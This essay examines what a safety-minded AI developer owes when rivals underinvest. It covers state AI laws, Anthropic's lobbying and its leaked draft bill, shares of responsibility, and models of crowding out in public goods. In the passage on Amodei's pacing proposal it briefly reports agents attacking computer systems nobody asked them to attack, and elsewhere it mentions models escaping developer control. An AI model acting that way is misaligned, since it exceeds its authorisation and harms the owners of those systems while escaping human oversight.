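The first two American state laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom the month before, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. Anthropic had no official position on the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and its co-founder Jack Clark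 criticised the bill as too broad. Both companies welcomed the revised version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, but repeated that they wanted a federal standard.

People and companies in the industry also gave money to opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

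If we counted lobbying in units, as with the testing programme, a company that funded a campaign against a good law would have contributed a negative amount, which the willing developers would have to offset before they made any progress. Anthropic's $20 million was a fifth of what one opposing fund started with, but far more than a company needs to spend to say it supports regulation.

Anthropic's requests also changed. In January 2026, Amodei still thought that transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and warned that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

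He proposed three steps. First, leading developers would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government support, partly because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.

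Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law that would include a "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a limit of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily started to observe a shorter one. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

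This closely follows the third answer, because Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own and much longer once its rivals had to wait too. If safety calls for a wait of 60 to 90 days, the 14-day wait falls roughly 46 to 76 days short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that Amodei puts too little weight on an international deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, a developer that lobbies only for a national law is pressing the wrong rivals, or at least too few of them.

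Developers can also press rivals without waiting for legislation. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices led them to choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he has a stake in the matter, but the method takes little effort.

### The leaked bill

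In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

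Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that safety advocates objected strongly to the bill. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that nothing would require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.

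The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would do the same. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

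The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says that developers should have to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that third parties should decide whether the argument is good enough. The draft would reverse this burden of proof by requiring the government to prove to a court that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its existing proposals as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety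 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the bill. In December Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Mowshowitz accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but says a draft anchors later bargaining, so offering this one suggests that Anthropic would settle for something weak. This is the objection that matters most for the third answer. The point of advocacy is to get rivals to do more, and a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws could leave them doing less. Amodei's explanation doesn't help much, because if pressing for good rules is a large part of what a careful developer owes, its chief executive should read the rules it proposes.

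### Whether lobbying serves the lobbyist

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, or getting rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because a law that requires what one developer already does costs that developer almost nothing, while its rivals have to pay to catch up. If Karnofsky is right that policymakers prefer to require existing practices, many AI laws will have this effect.

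A developer's gain from a law it lobbied for is often no objection to the law. If rivals have skipped a useful safeguard, the law is meant to make them pay for it, and the developer's gain doesn't leave the public worse off. The objection is stronger when a proposal protects the developer from the public's representatives, as the leaked draft did by making models hard to block. Hashim attributes that to the executive branch's recent targeting of Anthropic. Fear of arbitrary enforcement is understandable, but a developer acting on it is defending itself and can't count the effort towards what it owes anyone else.

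A useful check is whether the proposed rule would burden the developer more than its current practices do. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would. A law requiring the reports that Anthropic already publishes would add much less, so supporting one is worthwhile but not much of a sacrifice. The voluntary 14-day wait doesn't seem to have worried investors either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's prices are weak evidence.

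Critics can also complain that lobbying replaces more expensive duties. A developer can fund a policy team to support regulation, then cite that support when people ask why it hasn't paused or paid for the tests its rivals neglect. Nobody can hold it to a result, because legislators decide whether the law passes, so it could lobby unsuccessfully for years with little loss to itself. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, more than two years after it first planned to use its policy to encourage federal action.

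This complaint is stronger for some kinds of safety good than for others. Where each company must protect its own systems, the careful developer can't do that work for its rivals, so lobbying doesn't replace anything more demanding. But the careful developer could do the missing work on research and shared tests, and a campaign for a law next year does nothing for people who are at risk this year. For those goods, the third answer is plausible only as an addition to the duty to cover urgent gaps. It doesn't reduce the developer's own 30 units in either case.

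Developers could make compliance with the duty to lobby harder to fake. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which include policy goals. A developer could also set a deadline, campaigning for a year and then doing some of the missing tests itself if its rivals still hadn't done them. But announcing that plan would give those rivals a reason to make sure the law failed, which is the same worry Cohen raises about slack-taking.

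## Whether a developer is a bystander or a source of the risk

In cases like Singer's pond, the rescuers are bystanders who did not put the child in danger, and the argument about slack concerns how much a bystander owes when other bystanders won't help. A company that trains the most capable AI models is in a different position because it makes and sells one of the things that people need protection from.

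*Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?* (Chang, 2006) asks whether drug companies have a special duty to give medicine to people in poor countries who will die without it. Chang points out that the companies didn't make these people poor or sick, and that the people would still be in need if the companies had never existed. By contrast, if a leading AI developer had never existed, nobody could misuse its models, and the models couldn't escape human control.

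Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares developers to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a canal bridge that is starting to lift, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks his passengers, AI companies have not asked the public. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over any large project, so Häggström suggests democratic consent instead. He thinks developers don't have that either.

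### Paying for one's own risk

Suppose a developer's model helps criminals find flaws in hospital software, and the developer then pays engineers to fix the flaws. The repairs are a safety good because they protect even hospitals that never bought anything from the company. Suppose also that its rivals' models helped criminals in the same way, but the rivals pay for no repairs. If the developer's own model accounts for a third of the danger, the developer is responsible for the first third of the repair bill, and only what it pays beyond that covers for others.

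Paying that first third isn't beneficence, so Murphy's limit doesn't reduce that share. The developer also has to expect to pay some of the bill as ordinary business practice. Under the United Nations' standards, companies should have ways to provide a remedy for harms they cause or contribute to, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The role of companies' leverage to respect & promote human rights* (2014).

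Being a source of the risk doesn't automatically make a developer responsible for its rivals' shares. In Miller's example of the borrowed car, Ben and Charles both caused the damage, but Miller thinks Charles owes only half even if Ben won't pay. In the example of the five asbestos mines, however, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. Many AI risks look more like the asbestos case, because if two companies' models both helped with an attack, there may be no fact about which part of the damage each company caused.

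It is odd to speak of repair when the harm hasn't happened yet. Hsieh (2017), in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, bases managers' duties on the ordinary duty not to harm people, and admits that risk is an unsolved problem for this approach. If people have a claim against every risk of harm, almost all activity is wrong, including driving to work. So developers must be allowed to impose some risk, but nobody agrees on how much. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately, because the risks add up across releases and companies. If each release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

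However, a developer can owe money for precautions without having done anything wrong. A quarry that blasts rock lawfully still has to pay for a fence and a warning siren. For the same reason, a developer can owe part of the cost of testing its models and protecting other people from them without admitting that the models are unacceptably dangerous.

### The reply that the world is safer with us in it

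A careful developer can answer that its presence lowers the total risk, since less careful companies would continue without it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not pausing alone. The idea has a long history in the industry. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each company entered the race as the safer developer, but also added another competitor.

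Suppose that without the careful developer, its rivals would create a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period, and that the careful developer's own models add two percentage points. Its presence lowers the total risk only if it brings the risk from its rivals below 8%. It might do this by publishing safety research that they use, hiring people who would otherwise have worked for them, or showing legislators that a safeguard is practical. But it might also raise the risk from its rivals by giving them techniques to copy and increasing the competition they face.

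Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, sets out tests for this sort of reasoning. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on its alignment and superalignment teams. On Saunders's definition, a company is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's. Adapted to the claim about total risk, the tests require quite a lot to be true:

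- The developer has accurate information about how close its rivals are. A company just behind may have got there by copying the leader and may be unable to overtake it, in which case the leader has helped to create the threat it cites.
- The rivals are much worse. Saunders thinks some Western developers would be more responsible than others, but is unsure how much more, and thinks the difference could change.
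- The expected benefit is far larger than the risk. Saunders thinks a benefit 1.1 times the cost isn't enough, and that ten times might be, if independent reviewers have checked the case.
- The developer has seriously tried alternatives, such as negotiation, and has written down what would make it stop.

The claim also has to hold for each decision, because a company could lower the total risk by existing and still raise it by releasing one model too early.

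Nobody can observe what would happen without the careful developer, so neither the developer nor its critics can show whether its reply is true. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers to show before release that the risk is small. That burden seems right for this reply too, because the people exposed to the risk didn't choose it and the company profits from being believed. Häggström also lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely explanations for developers' conduct, but insists that explaining the conduct doesn't excuse it.

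Even if the reply is true and gives the developer a good reason to stay in business, it doesn't cancel what the developer owes while it operates. Imagine a ferry company that opens on a river where the existing boats often sink. Its boats are sounder, and fewer people drown. It must still buy lifejackets for its own passengers, and it can't call them a gift just because those passengers used to travel on worse boats.

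### Three ways to divide a bill of 100 units

How much of a developer's safety work counts as its own share depends on how we measure shares. Suppose three developers make up an industry and together owe the public 100 units of safety work this year. Developer A has 60% of the industry's revenue, B has 30% and C has 10%. A is more careful, so it accounts for only 20% of the risk, while B and C account for 40% each. If A supplies 40 units, it does 20 fewer than its share by revenue but 20 more than its share by risk.

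| Basis for shares | A owes | B owes | C owes | A's 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 6⅔ above its share |
| Revenue | 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 below its share |
| Contribution to risk | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 above its share |

A has done twice its share if shares are set by contribution to risk, but only two-thirds of its share if they are set by revenue. If risk and revenue are given equal weight, A owes exactly 40, which is the amount it has supplied.

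The choice of measure also determines who is shirking. Suppose B and C supply 10 units each, which leaves 40 units undone. Measured by revenue, C has done its share, and A and B are each 20 units short. Measured by contribution to risk, B and C are each 30 short, and A has a complaint against both of them. So A might publicly accuse C of burden dumping when, by another reasonable measure, C is the only one of the three that has done its share. The philosophical positions differ only once A has done its share. If revenue is the right basis, it has not, and Singer, Murphy and Miller can all tell A to supply 20 more units.

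Revenue and risk correspond roughly to the bases philosophers use to divide the costs of climate change. Revenue stands in for benefit and ability to pay, and it has the major advantage that accountants can check it. It is a better guide to benefit than to ability to pay, because a company can have large sales and still lose money.

Assigning shares by contribution to risk fits the idea that a developer is a source of danger, and it gives a company a reason to make its own products safer, since that reduces its share. But there is no agreed way to measure contribution. It is unclear whether a company's share should reflect the models it sells now or everything it has released, and whether the company with the most capable model accounts for most of the risk, however careful it is. It is also unclear whether a company that speeds up the race is responsible for the risk created when rivals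 skip safety work to keep up.

A would like to settle these questions in its own favour, because if it persuaded everyone that its presence lowers the total risk, it could claim that its share by contribution is zero and that all 40 units are a gift. Part of that claim might rest on safety research that made B and C less dangerous. A would then have to choose between counting the research as part of its 40 units and using it to reduce its share of the risk, since doing both would count the same work twice.

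Equal division has little to recommend it unless the companies are alike. Revenue seems a safer basis than risk until someone independent can measure risk, with an extra charge for any harm that investigators can trace to a particular company's model. A developer that says it is covering for its rivals should say which measure it is using, and its claim is much more convincing if it also holds under a measure that doesn't favor the company.

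### Firms that are uniquely able to help

A developer may owe more than an ordinary bystander even for risks it didn't create, because it can do things that others can't. In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes* (2006), the business ethicist Thomas Dunfee made this argument about drug companies and AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. He holds that firms with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to it. They must spend at least the largest of four figures: what the firm spent on social initiatives in its most recent year, its five-year trend, its industry's average and the national average. A firm in financial trouble may spend less, and a firm may continue other social projects if the case for them is equally strong.

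Suppose that for one developer these figures are $30 million, $35 million, $10 million and $15 million. It owes at least $35 million, the largest of the four. Its rivals' neglect lowers the industry average but can't bring the developer's minimum below the level set by its own past spending. Their neglect doesn't raise the minimum either, so Dunfee's rule isn't a duty to make up for what rivals fail to spend. An awkward side effect of the rule is that a company that spends generously this year raises its own minimum for next year, while one that has always spent little is held only to the averages.

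Chang objects to singling out drug companies. If being able to save lives cheaply creates a duty to do so, McDonald's and Coca-Cola have that duty too, because their money could save lives. Moral theories apply the same principles to everybody, so Chang thinks it incoherent to require one profitable industry to rescue people and another only to avoid harming them. A similar argument would give any rich company a duty to fund AI safety research. But some of that research requires access to unreleased models, which a developer can give researchers and an outside donor can't. The developer also helped to create the need for the research, whereas Chang says drug companies didn't create the need for their drugs.

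Friedland (2015) argues in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist* that the better placed a company is to help, the more it owes, as long as helping doesn't put it at undue risk. Friedland applies this to food companies and obesity, and to corporate emissions and climate change. These are strange examples of assistance, because companies that sell unhealthy food or burn fossil fuels helped to cause the problems and so are only partly rescuers. For the same reason, the examples are closer to an AI developer's situation than the drowning child is.

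### Ruggie's limit and Wood's reply

There was a long dispute at the United Nations over whether a firm must also use its influence over others. John Ruggie, a political scientist who was the UN's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, held that companies must respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to them. He rejected the idea that a company is responsible wherever it has *leverage*, or the ability to influence what others do. He argued that a company can't be responsible for every organisation it might influence, and that being able to help doesn't show that one ought to. He also worried that governments would leave their own work to rich companies. His framework describes corporations as "specialized economic organs, not democratic public interest institutions" (quoted in Hsieh 2021).

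The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which Ruggie drafted, were less strict about this. They distinguish three situations, which Wood (2012) describes in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*. A company that causes a harm must stop it. A company that contributes to a harm must end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm as far as possible. A company that did not contribute to a harm but is directly linked to it through a business relationship should use whatever leverage it has, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if it can't.

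Wood would go further, holding that a company has a duty to use its leverage when the threat to human rights is substantial and the company has a morally significant connection to the victims or the wrongdoer and can make an appreciable difference with only modest sacrifice. The duty gets stronger as the connection, the leverage and the threat increase. If one company is poisoning a town's water, for example, other companies in the town have more of a duty to press it to stop than companies elsewhere. A company that can't succeed alone may still have to act. Wood discusses a case in which the patrons of a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no single patron could have stopped it, each had a duty to try to get the others to help stop it.

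If a careful developer is a bystander to the danger from a model its rival has released, the two accounts disagree about what it must do. Ruggie's principles would probably require nothing of the careful developer, because competing with a company isn't a business relationship with it in any obvious sense. Wood would ask for a reasonable effort to change the rival's behaviour, because Wood counts competitors and industry associations among a company's relationships and the danger concerns the kind of product the careful developer sells. On Wood's account, the careful developer would have to press the rival but not do the rival's safety work itself.

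But if the careful developer contributes to the same danger, for example because both companies' models help the same kind of attacker, even Ruggie's principles require it to use its leverage to reduce the danger that remains after it has dealt with its own part. For most of the AI risks that worry people, whether the developer is a contributor therefore matters more than whether Wood or Ruggie is right about bystanders.

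Hsieh (2009), in *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, argues from the duty not to harm that multinationals operating in countries without well-ordered institutions have a responsibility to promote them. The argument also applies to AI. Where no regulator can inspect a model and no court can easily trace an injury to it, a developer is more likely to do harm that nobody corrects, so helping to build those institutions is part of operating safely. If that is right, pressing for regulation falls under the duty not to harm rather than charity, and Murphy's limit doesn't apply to it.

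*For Better or For Worse* (Wettstein 2010) agrees that corporations must promote just institutions but denies that this follows from a duty to do no harm. Wettstein thinks it requires a positive duty, perhaps one that comes with the political authority some corporations have acquired. The objection is strongest against a firm that could avoid harm by being careful on its own. A developer that can't tell whether its own safeguards are adequate has a greater need for an outside check, so Hsieh's argument is stronger for that developer than for a clothing company that could avoid harm by paying its workers properly.

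Hsieh is also wary of corporate influence, and asks whether large donations and privileged access to legislators are compatible with citizens' equal say in making laws. Some duties clearly hold despite that concern. Hsieh cites the philosopher Wayne Norman, who holds that companies should at least not engage destructively with attempts to find reasonable regulation, a standard a developer can meet without spending anything.

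### Shareholders and public-benefit status

The economist Milton Friedman made the more basic objection that managers work for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. A manager who spends profits on social causes, he argued, is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. At Hsieh's talk on corporate aid at the Wharton business school, an audience member made the related point that firms "are not passers-by" and that duties to help belong to their owners, Knowledge at Wharton reported.

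Friedman's wording allows for some safety spending. Hsieh quotes the 1970 essay, where Friedman writes that managers must also follow the basic rules of society, including those "embodied in ethical custom". A rule against endangering strangers for profit is about as well established as any. Hsieh adds that the duty not to harm applies to managers as people, whatever the purpose of a business. Since the owners couldn't rightly impose the risk themselves, they can't rightly hire someone to do it for them.

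The objection therefore has little force when a developer pays for the risk it creates, because that is a cost of doing business, like the quarry's fence. It is stronger when the developer covers for rivals, because the company is then spending its owners' money on somebody else's job, but even then it isn't decisive. The Wharton audience also discussed a cab driver who doesn't own the cab and sees someone in need of rescue. Few cab owners would want him to drive on, and even fewer would be entitled to insist on it. Friedman might prefer the company to pay dividends and let shareholders donate them, but shareholders can't publish a safety method that only the company knows.

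Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI turned its commercial arm into one in October 2025. Such a company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This removes most of Friedman's objection, because investors bought shares in a company that told them it would pursue something besides profit. A director can approve 20 extra units of safety work without having to show that the work will recover its cost.

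The status doesn't specify how directors must strike the balance, so a board could meet the legal standard while supplying 20 units or 60. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that standard, and generally only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. The status also doesn't change how much risk the company's models create. An ordinary corporation with the same models and revenue would owe the same share of the 100 units and have just as much to repair.

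## Whether one party's contributions displace another's

A careful developer's extra safety work protects the public only to the extent that its rivals don't cut back in response. Whether they would is a factual question that economists have worked on for decades, mostly by studying people who give to charity and countries that reduce pollution.

### Two neighbours and a flood warning system

Suppose Ruth and Omar live beside the same river and have 100 units of money each. Each divides it between private spending and a flood warning system, which protects them equally whoever pays for it. If Ruth gives *g*₁ and Omar gives *g*₂, Ruth's satisfaction is

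ln(100 − *g*₁) + *a* ln(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

and Omar's has the same form. The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. The number *a* measures how much a person cares about the warning system compared with private spending.

Ruth gives until she would benefit equally from giving or keeping the next unit, which happens at *g*₁ = (100*a* − *g*₂) ÷ (1 + *a*). If *a* is 1, she gives 50 minus half of Omar's gift. If Omar's *a* is also 1, they settle at 33.3 each, and the system gets 66.7. This is the only pair of gifts that neither wants to change. Both would be happier if each gave 50, but each would then be tempted to give less.

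Now suppose Ruth commits to 50. Omar drops to 25, and the total rises only to 75. She has added 16.7 units and he has withdrawn 8.3, which offsets half of her increase. Her extra contribution is like a windfall for Omar, and he spends half of it privately.

If Omar cares much less about floods, with an *a* of 0.25, he gives 20 when Ruth gives nothing. He cuts his contribution by 0.8 units for each unit she gives, so he gives nothing once she gives 25.

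| Ruth gives | Omar gives if *a* = 1 | Total | Omar gives if *a* = 0.25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 12 | 22 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 0 | 75 |

The reluctant Omar is the worse partner at first, because four-fifths of Ruth's early giving replaces his. Once she gives 25 or more, he has nothing left to withdraw, so every further unit she gives adds a full unit to the total. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, uses diagrams to prove the general point that once one party gives nothing, it still gives nothing when the other gives more.

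The worry about free-riding therefore applies only where the rival would otherwise have contributed, and the loss cannot exceed what the rival would have given. Cohen's worry about slack-taking has the same limit. But a rival may contribute nothing today because another party's contributions have already displaced its own. The reluctant Omar gives nothing when Ruth gives 50 units, but he would give 20 if she stopped, so her 50 raise the total by only 30.

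In this model, Omar never fully offsets Ruth's increase, because he spends part of any windfall on the warning system. In Varian's model of system reliability, by contrast, each party wants a fixed total regardless of its wealth, so it cuts its own contribution by one unit for every unit that someone else adds.

The total also depends on the order of moves. Suppose both neighbours have an *a* of 1 and Ruth, who cares only about her own satisfaction, can commit first. Her best move is to commit to giving nothing, which leaves Omar to give 50, so the total is 50 instead of 66.7. This is a numerical example of Chahboun's game of Chicken. Being able to commit raises the total only if the person who can do so cares about more than her own satisfaction.

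### When displacement is complete

The best-known theoretical result is more extreme. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that moving money between contributors does not change the total they provide. If someone takes 20 units from Ruth and gives them to Omar, and both have an *a* of 1, Ruth cuts her gift from 33.3 to 13.3 and Omar raises his from 33.3 to 53.3. The warning system still gets 66.7, and each of them still has 66.7 left for private spending.

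The proof is short. A contributor's private spending depends on prices and on the total amount of the public good, because she gives until the two are in balance. In the example, balance means that private spending equals the total. Adding up everybody's budget gives

*Y* = *qG* + *C*₁(*G*) + … + *C*ₙ(*G*)

where *Y* is everyone's income added together, *q* is the price of a unit of the public good, *G* is the total provided and *C*ᵢ(*G*) is what person *i* spends privately at that total. Individual incomes have dropped out of the equation, so the total depends only on *Y*. Ruth and Omar's version is 200 = *G* + *G* + *G*. The result holds even if people have quite different tastes.

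The result depends on several conditions. People must pay voluntarily for a single public good, take one another's contributions as given, and care about the total but not about who supplied it. Everyone who gains or loses money must already be a contributor, and nobody may lose more than they were contributing.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalized the result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). They proved that the model has exactly one equilibrium if people want more of both the private and the public good as they get richer, and they worked out what happens when Warr's conditions fail. Small transfers among contributors leave total contributions unchanged, but larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total. If Ruth has only 50 units and Omar has 150, she gives nothing, he gives 75, and the system gets more than it did when they were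 equally rich.

Taxes work the same way. Suppose the local council takes 10 units from each neighbour and spends all 20 on the warning system. Each neighbour then cuts their voluntary gift by 10, and the total stays at 66.7. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), describes this as crowding out "dollar-for-dollar".

Voluntary extra work can still make a difference. The council taxed people who could undo the tax by giving less. When Ruth commits to 50 of her own accord, she doesn't undo her own gift, and Omar offsets only half of the increase. Similarly, a levy might achieve nothing if every company was already contributing more than the levy, but one company's decision to do more would still achieve something.

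A negligent party's contributions can also displace a conscientious party's. Suppose Ruth gives 50 and Omar gives nothing, and a law then forces him to give 10. If Ruth keeps following her own interest, she cuts her gift to 45, so the law adds 5 units instead of 10. Anyone who advocates rules that bind a negligent rival should therefore check that the conscientious party doesn't quietly cut its own contributions once the rules pass.

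Faias and colleagues also cover cases with more than one public good. Suppose one person gives only to good A, another only to good B, and a third to both. If money moves from the A giver to the B giver, the third person shifts some giving from B to A, and both totals stay the same. So a contribution to one kind of safety work could displace a different kind, as long as some company funds both and moves its money to whichever is short of it.

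Their review also describes how non-contributors might gain by paying a contributor. Suppose only one of three people contributes to a public good, and each of the other two gives her a dollar. She is two dollars richer and puts some of that into the public good. If the increase is worth more than a dollar to each of the two who paid, all three gain. Developers that don't contribute could likewise be better off paying a careful one to do the shared work, though each would prefer that the others pay.

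### Why real displacement is usually partial

Economists distrusted these results almost at once because the model implies that, in a large population, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero and only the richest give. James Andreoni pointed out that this can't describe the American Red Cross or National Public Radio.

In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) proposed that people also benefit from the act of giving itself. This benefit, which he called a *warm glow*, can include relief from guilt or social pressure. People don't get it from someone else's gift, so that gift doesn't fully replace their own.

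The effect can be large. Suppose Ruth and Omar each divide the weight they put on the warning system equally between the total and the size of their own gift, so that satisfaction becomes ln(private spending) + ½ ln(total) + ½ ln(own gift). Each now starts by giving 42.9 units. If Ruth adds 16.7 units, Omar withdraws about 1.5, compared with 8.3 in the original model.

For companies, private returns work in much the same way as the warm glow that donors feel. A developer that runs its own safety research gains expertise and a reputation, and gives good researchers a reason to join. It gets little of this from reading a rival's paper, so it has some incentive to continue its own programme.

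In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni measured crowding out in a laboratory. He put students in anonymous groups of three and gave each seven tokens per round to keep or invest in a common fund. If everyone acted in their own interest, each would invest three tokens and earn 61 cents. If everyone invested six, each would earn $1.09, but a student who kept all seven while the others invested six would earn $2.10.

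Some of the students had to invest two tokens, which represented a tax. Since they would have invested three anyway, theory predicts that they should add just one more and match the untaxed students' total. They invested an average of 0.57 tokens more in total than the untaxed students, so the tax displaced voluntary investment equal to 71.5% of its value. The students played in the same group for four rounds before changing partners, and in the last round, when generosity could no longer influence a partner, the figure rose to 84%. The experiment used 108 students, including two extra groups to check that the layout of the payoff tables wasn't producing the result.

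Field studies find much less displacement. Andreoni cites estimates that government grants displace private donations to charity at rates of 28% and 5%, and a study of public radio that found a rate of about 13%. The experiment *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* found that moving money between group members left the total contributed unchanged, as Warr originally predicted, though individuals adjusted their gifts by less than his theory implies.

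The gap between 5% and 84% crowding out matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to contribute more. To raise the total by one unit, a contributor has to supply about 1.4 units if crowding out is 28%, and 3.5 if it is 71.5%. Andreoni designed his experiment to make complete crowding out as likely as possible, giving strangers tokens and a payoff table, while many donors to a radio station presumably have no idea what grants it receives. A few large companies that watch one another closely may resemble Andreoni's subjects more than radio donors do. But the companies also get those private returns from doing the work themselves, which the token game left out and for which nobody has a figure.

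People respond to what they expect as well as to what they see. In Hall's laboratory experiments, groups had to raise enough money for a public good, and contributions were refunded if they fell short. In some sessions, a group that failed went without the good, while in others the government paid for it with compulsory taxes. This government backstop made people less willing to contribute voluntarily. This is the nearest experimental evidence for Cohen's worry, though the participants knew that they would have to pay through taxes if their group failed. A rival has even less reason to contribute if it expects a careful developer to step in at the developer's expense.

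### When giving draws others in

All the models so far assume that Omar takes Ruth's gift as fixed and then does what suits him. But many people give more when others give more, which economists call *conditional co-operation*. The economist Robert Sugden, whose 1984 theory Faias and colleagues summarise, traced this to a rule of reciprocity. If others contribute at least what you think they should, you are obliged to make a similar contribution. Sugden proved that if everyone agrees on the right contribution, the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

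Reciprocity can reverse the result of the first example. Suppose Ruth and Omar, each with an *a* of 1, both think that 50 is the right amount, and Omar will give it if Ruth does. Her commitment to 50 now raises his gift from 33.3 to 50, and the total goes up by 33.3 units instead of 8.3. But reciprocity works this way only if the parties agree on each one's fair share, and AI developers who measure shares by revenue will disagree with those who measure them by risk. A company that thinks its rival is still giving less than a fair share won't feel obliged to match the rival's contribution.

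*Matching* doesn't require any sense of obligation. Suppose Ruth offers a unit for every unit that Omar gives. Each unit he gives then adds two to the total, so he gives 50, and the total reaches 100, the amount that suits them both best. With the reluctant Omar, Ruth could offer two and a half units for each of his. He would give 20, she would give 50, and the total would be 70. If she had given the same 50 units unconditionally, he would have given nothing.

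Matching works only if Ruth means her threat to withhold her money. If Omar refuses, it is still in her interest to give 50, and if he knows that, refusing is his best choice. A duty to take up slack makes her threat even less believable, because a person who accepts Singer's principle can't leave the people at risk unprotected to punish Omar for refusing. A careful developer that wants to use matching might have to hand the money to an independent body with instructions to release it only when rivals pay. It would then have to accept that the work might not happen, which is hard to justify if the risk is urgent, so matching is better suited to work that can wait.

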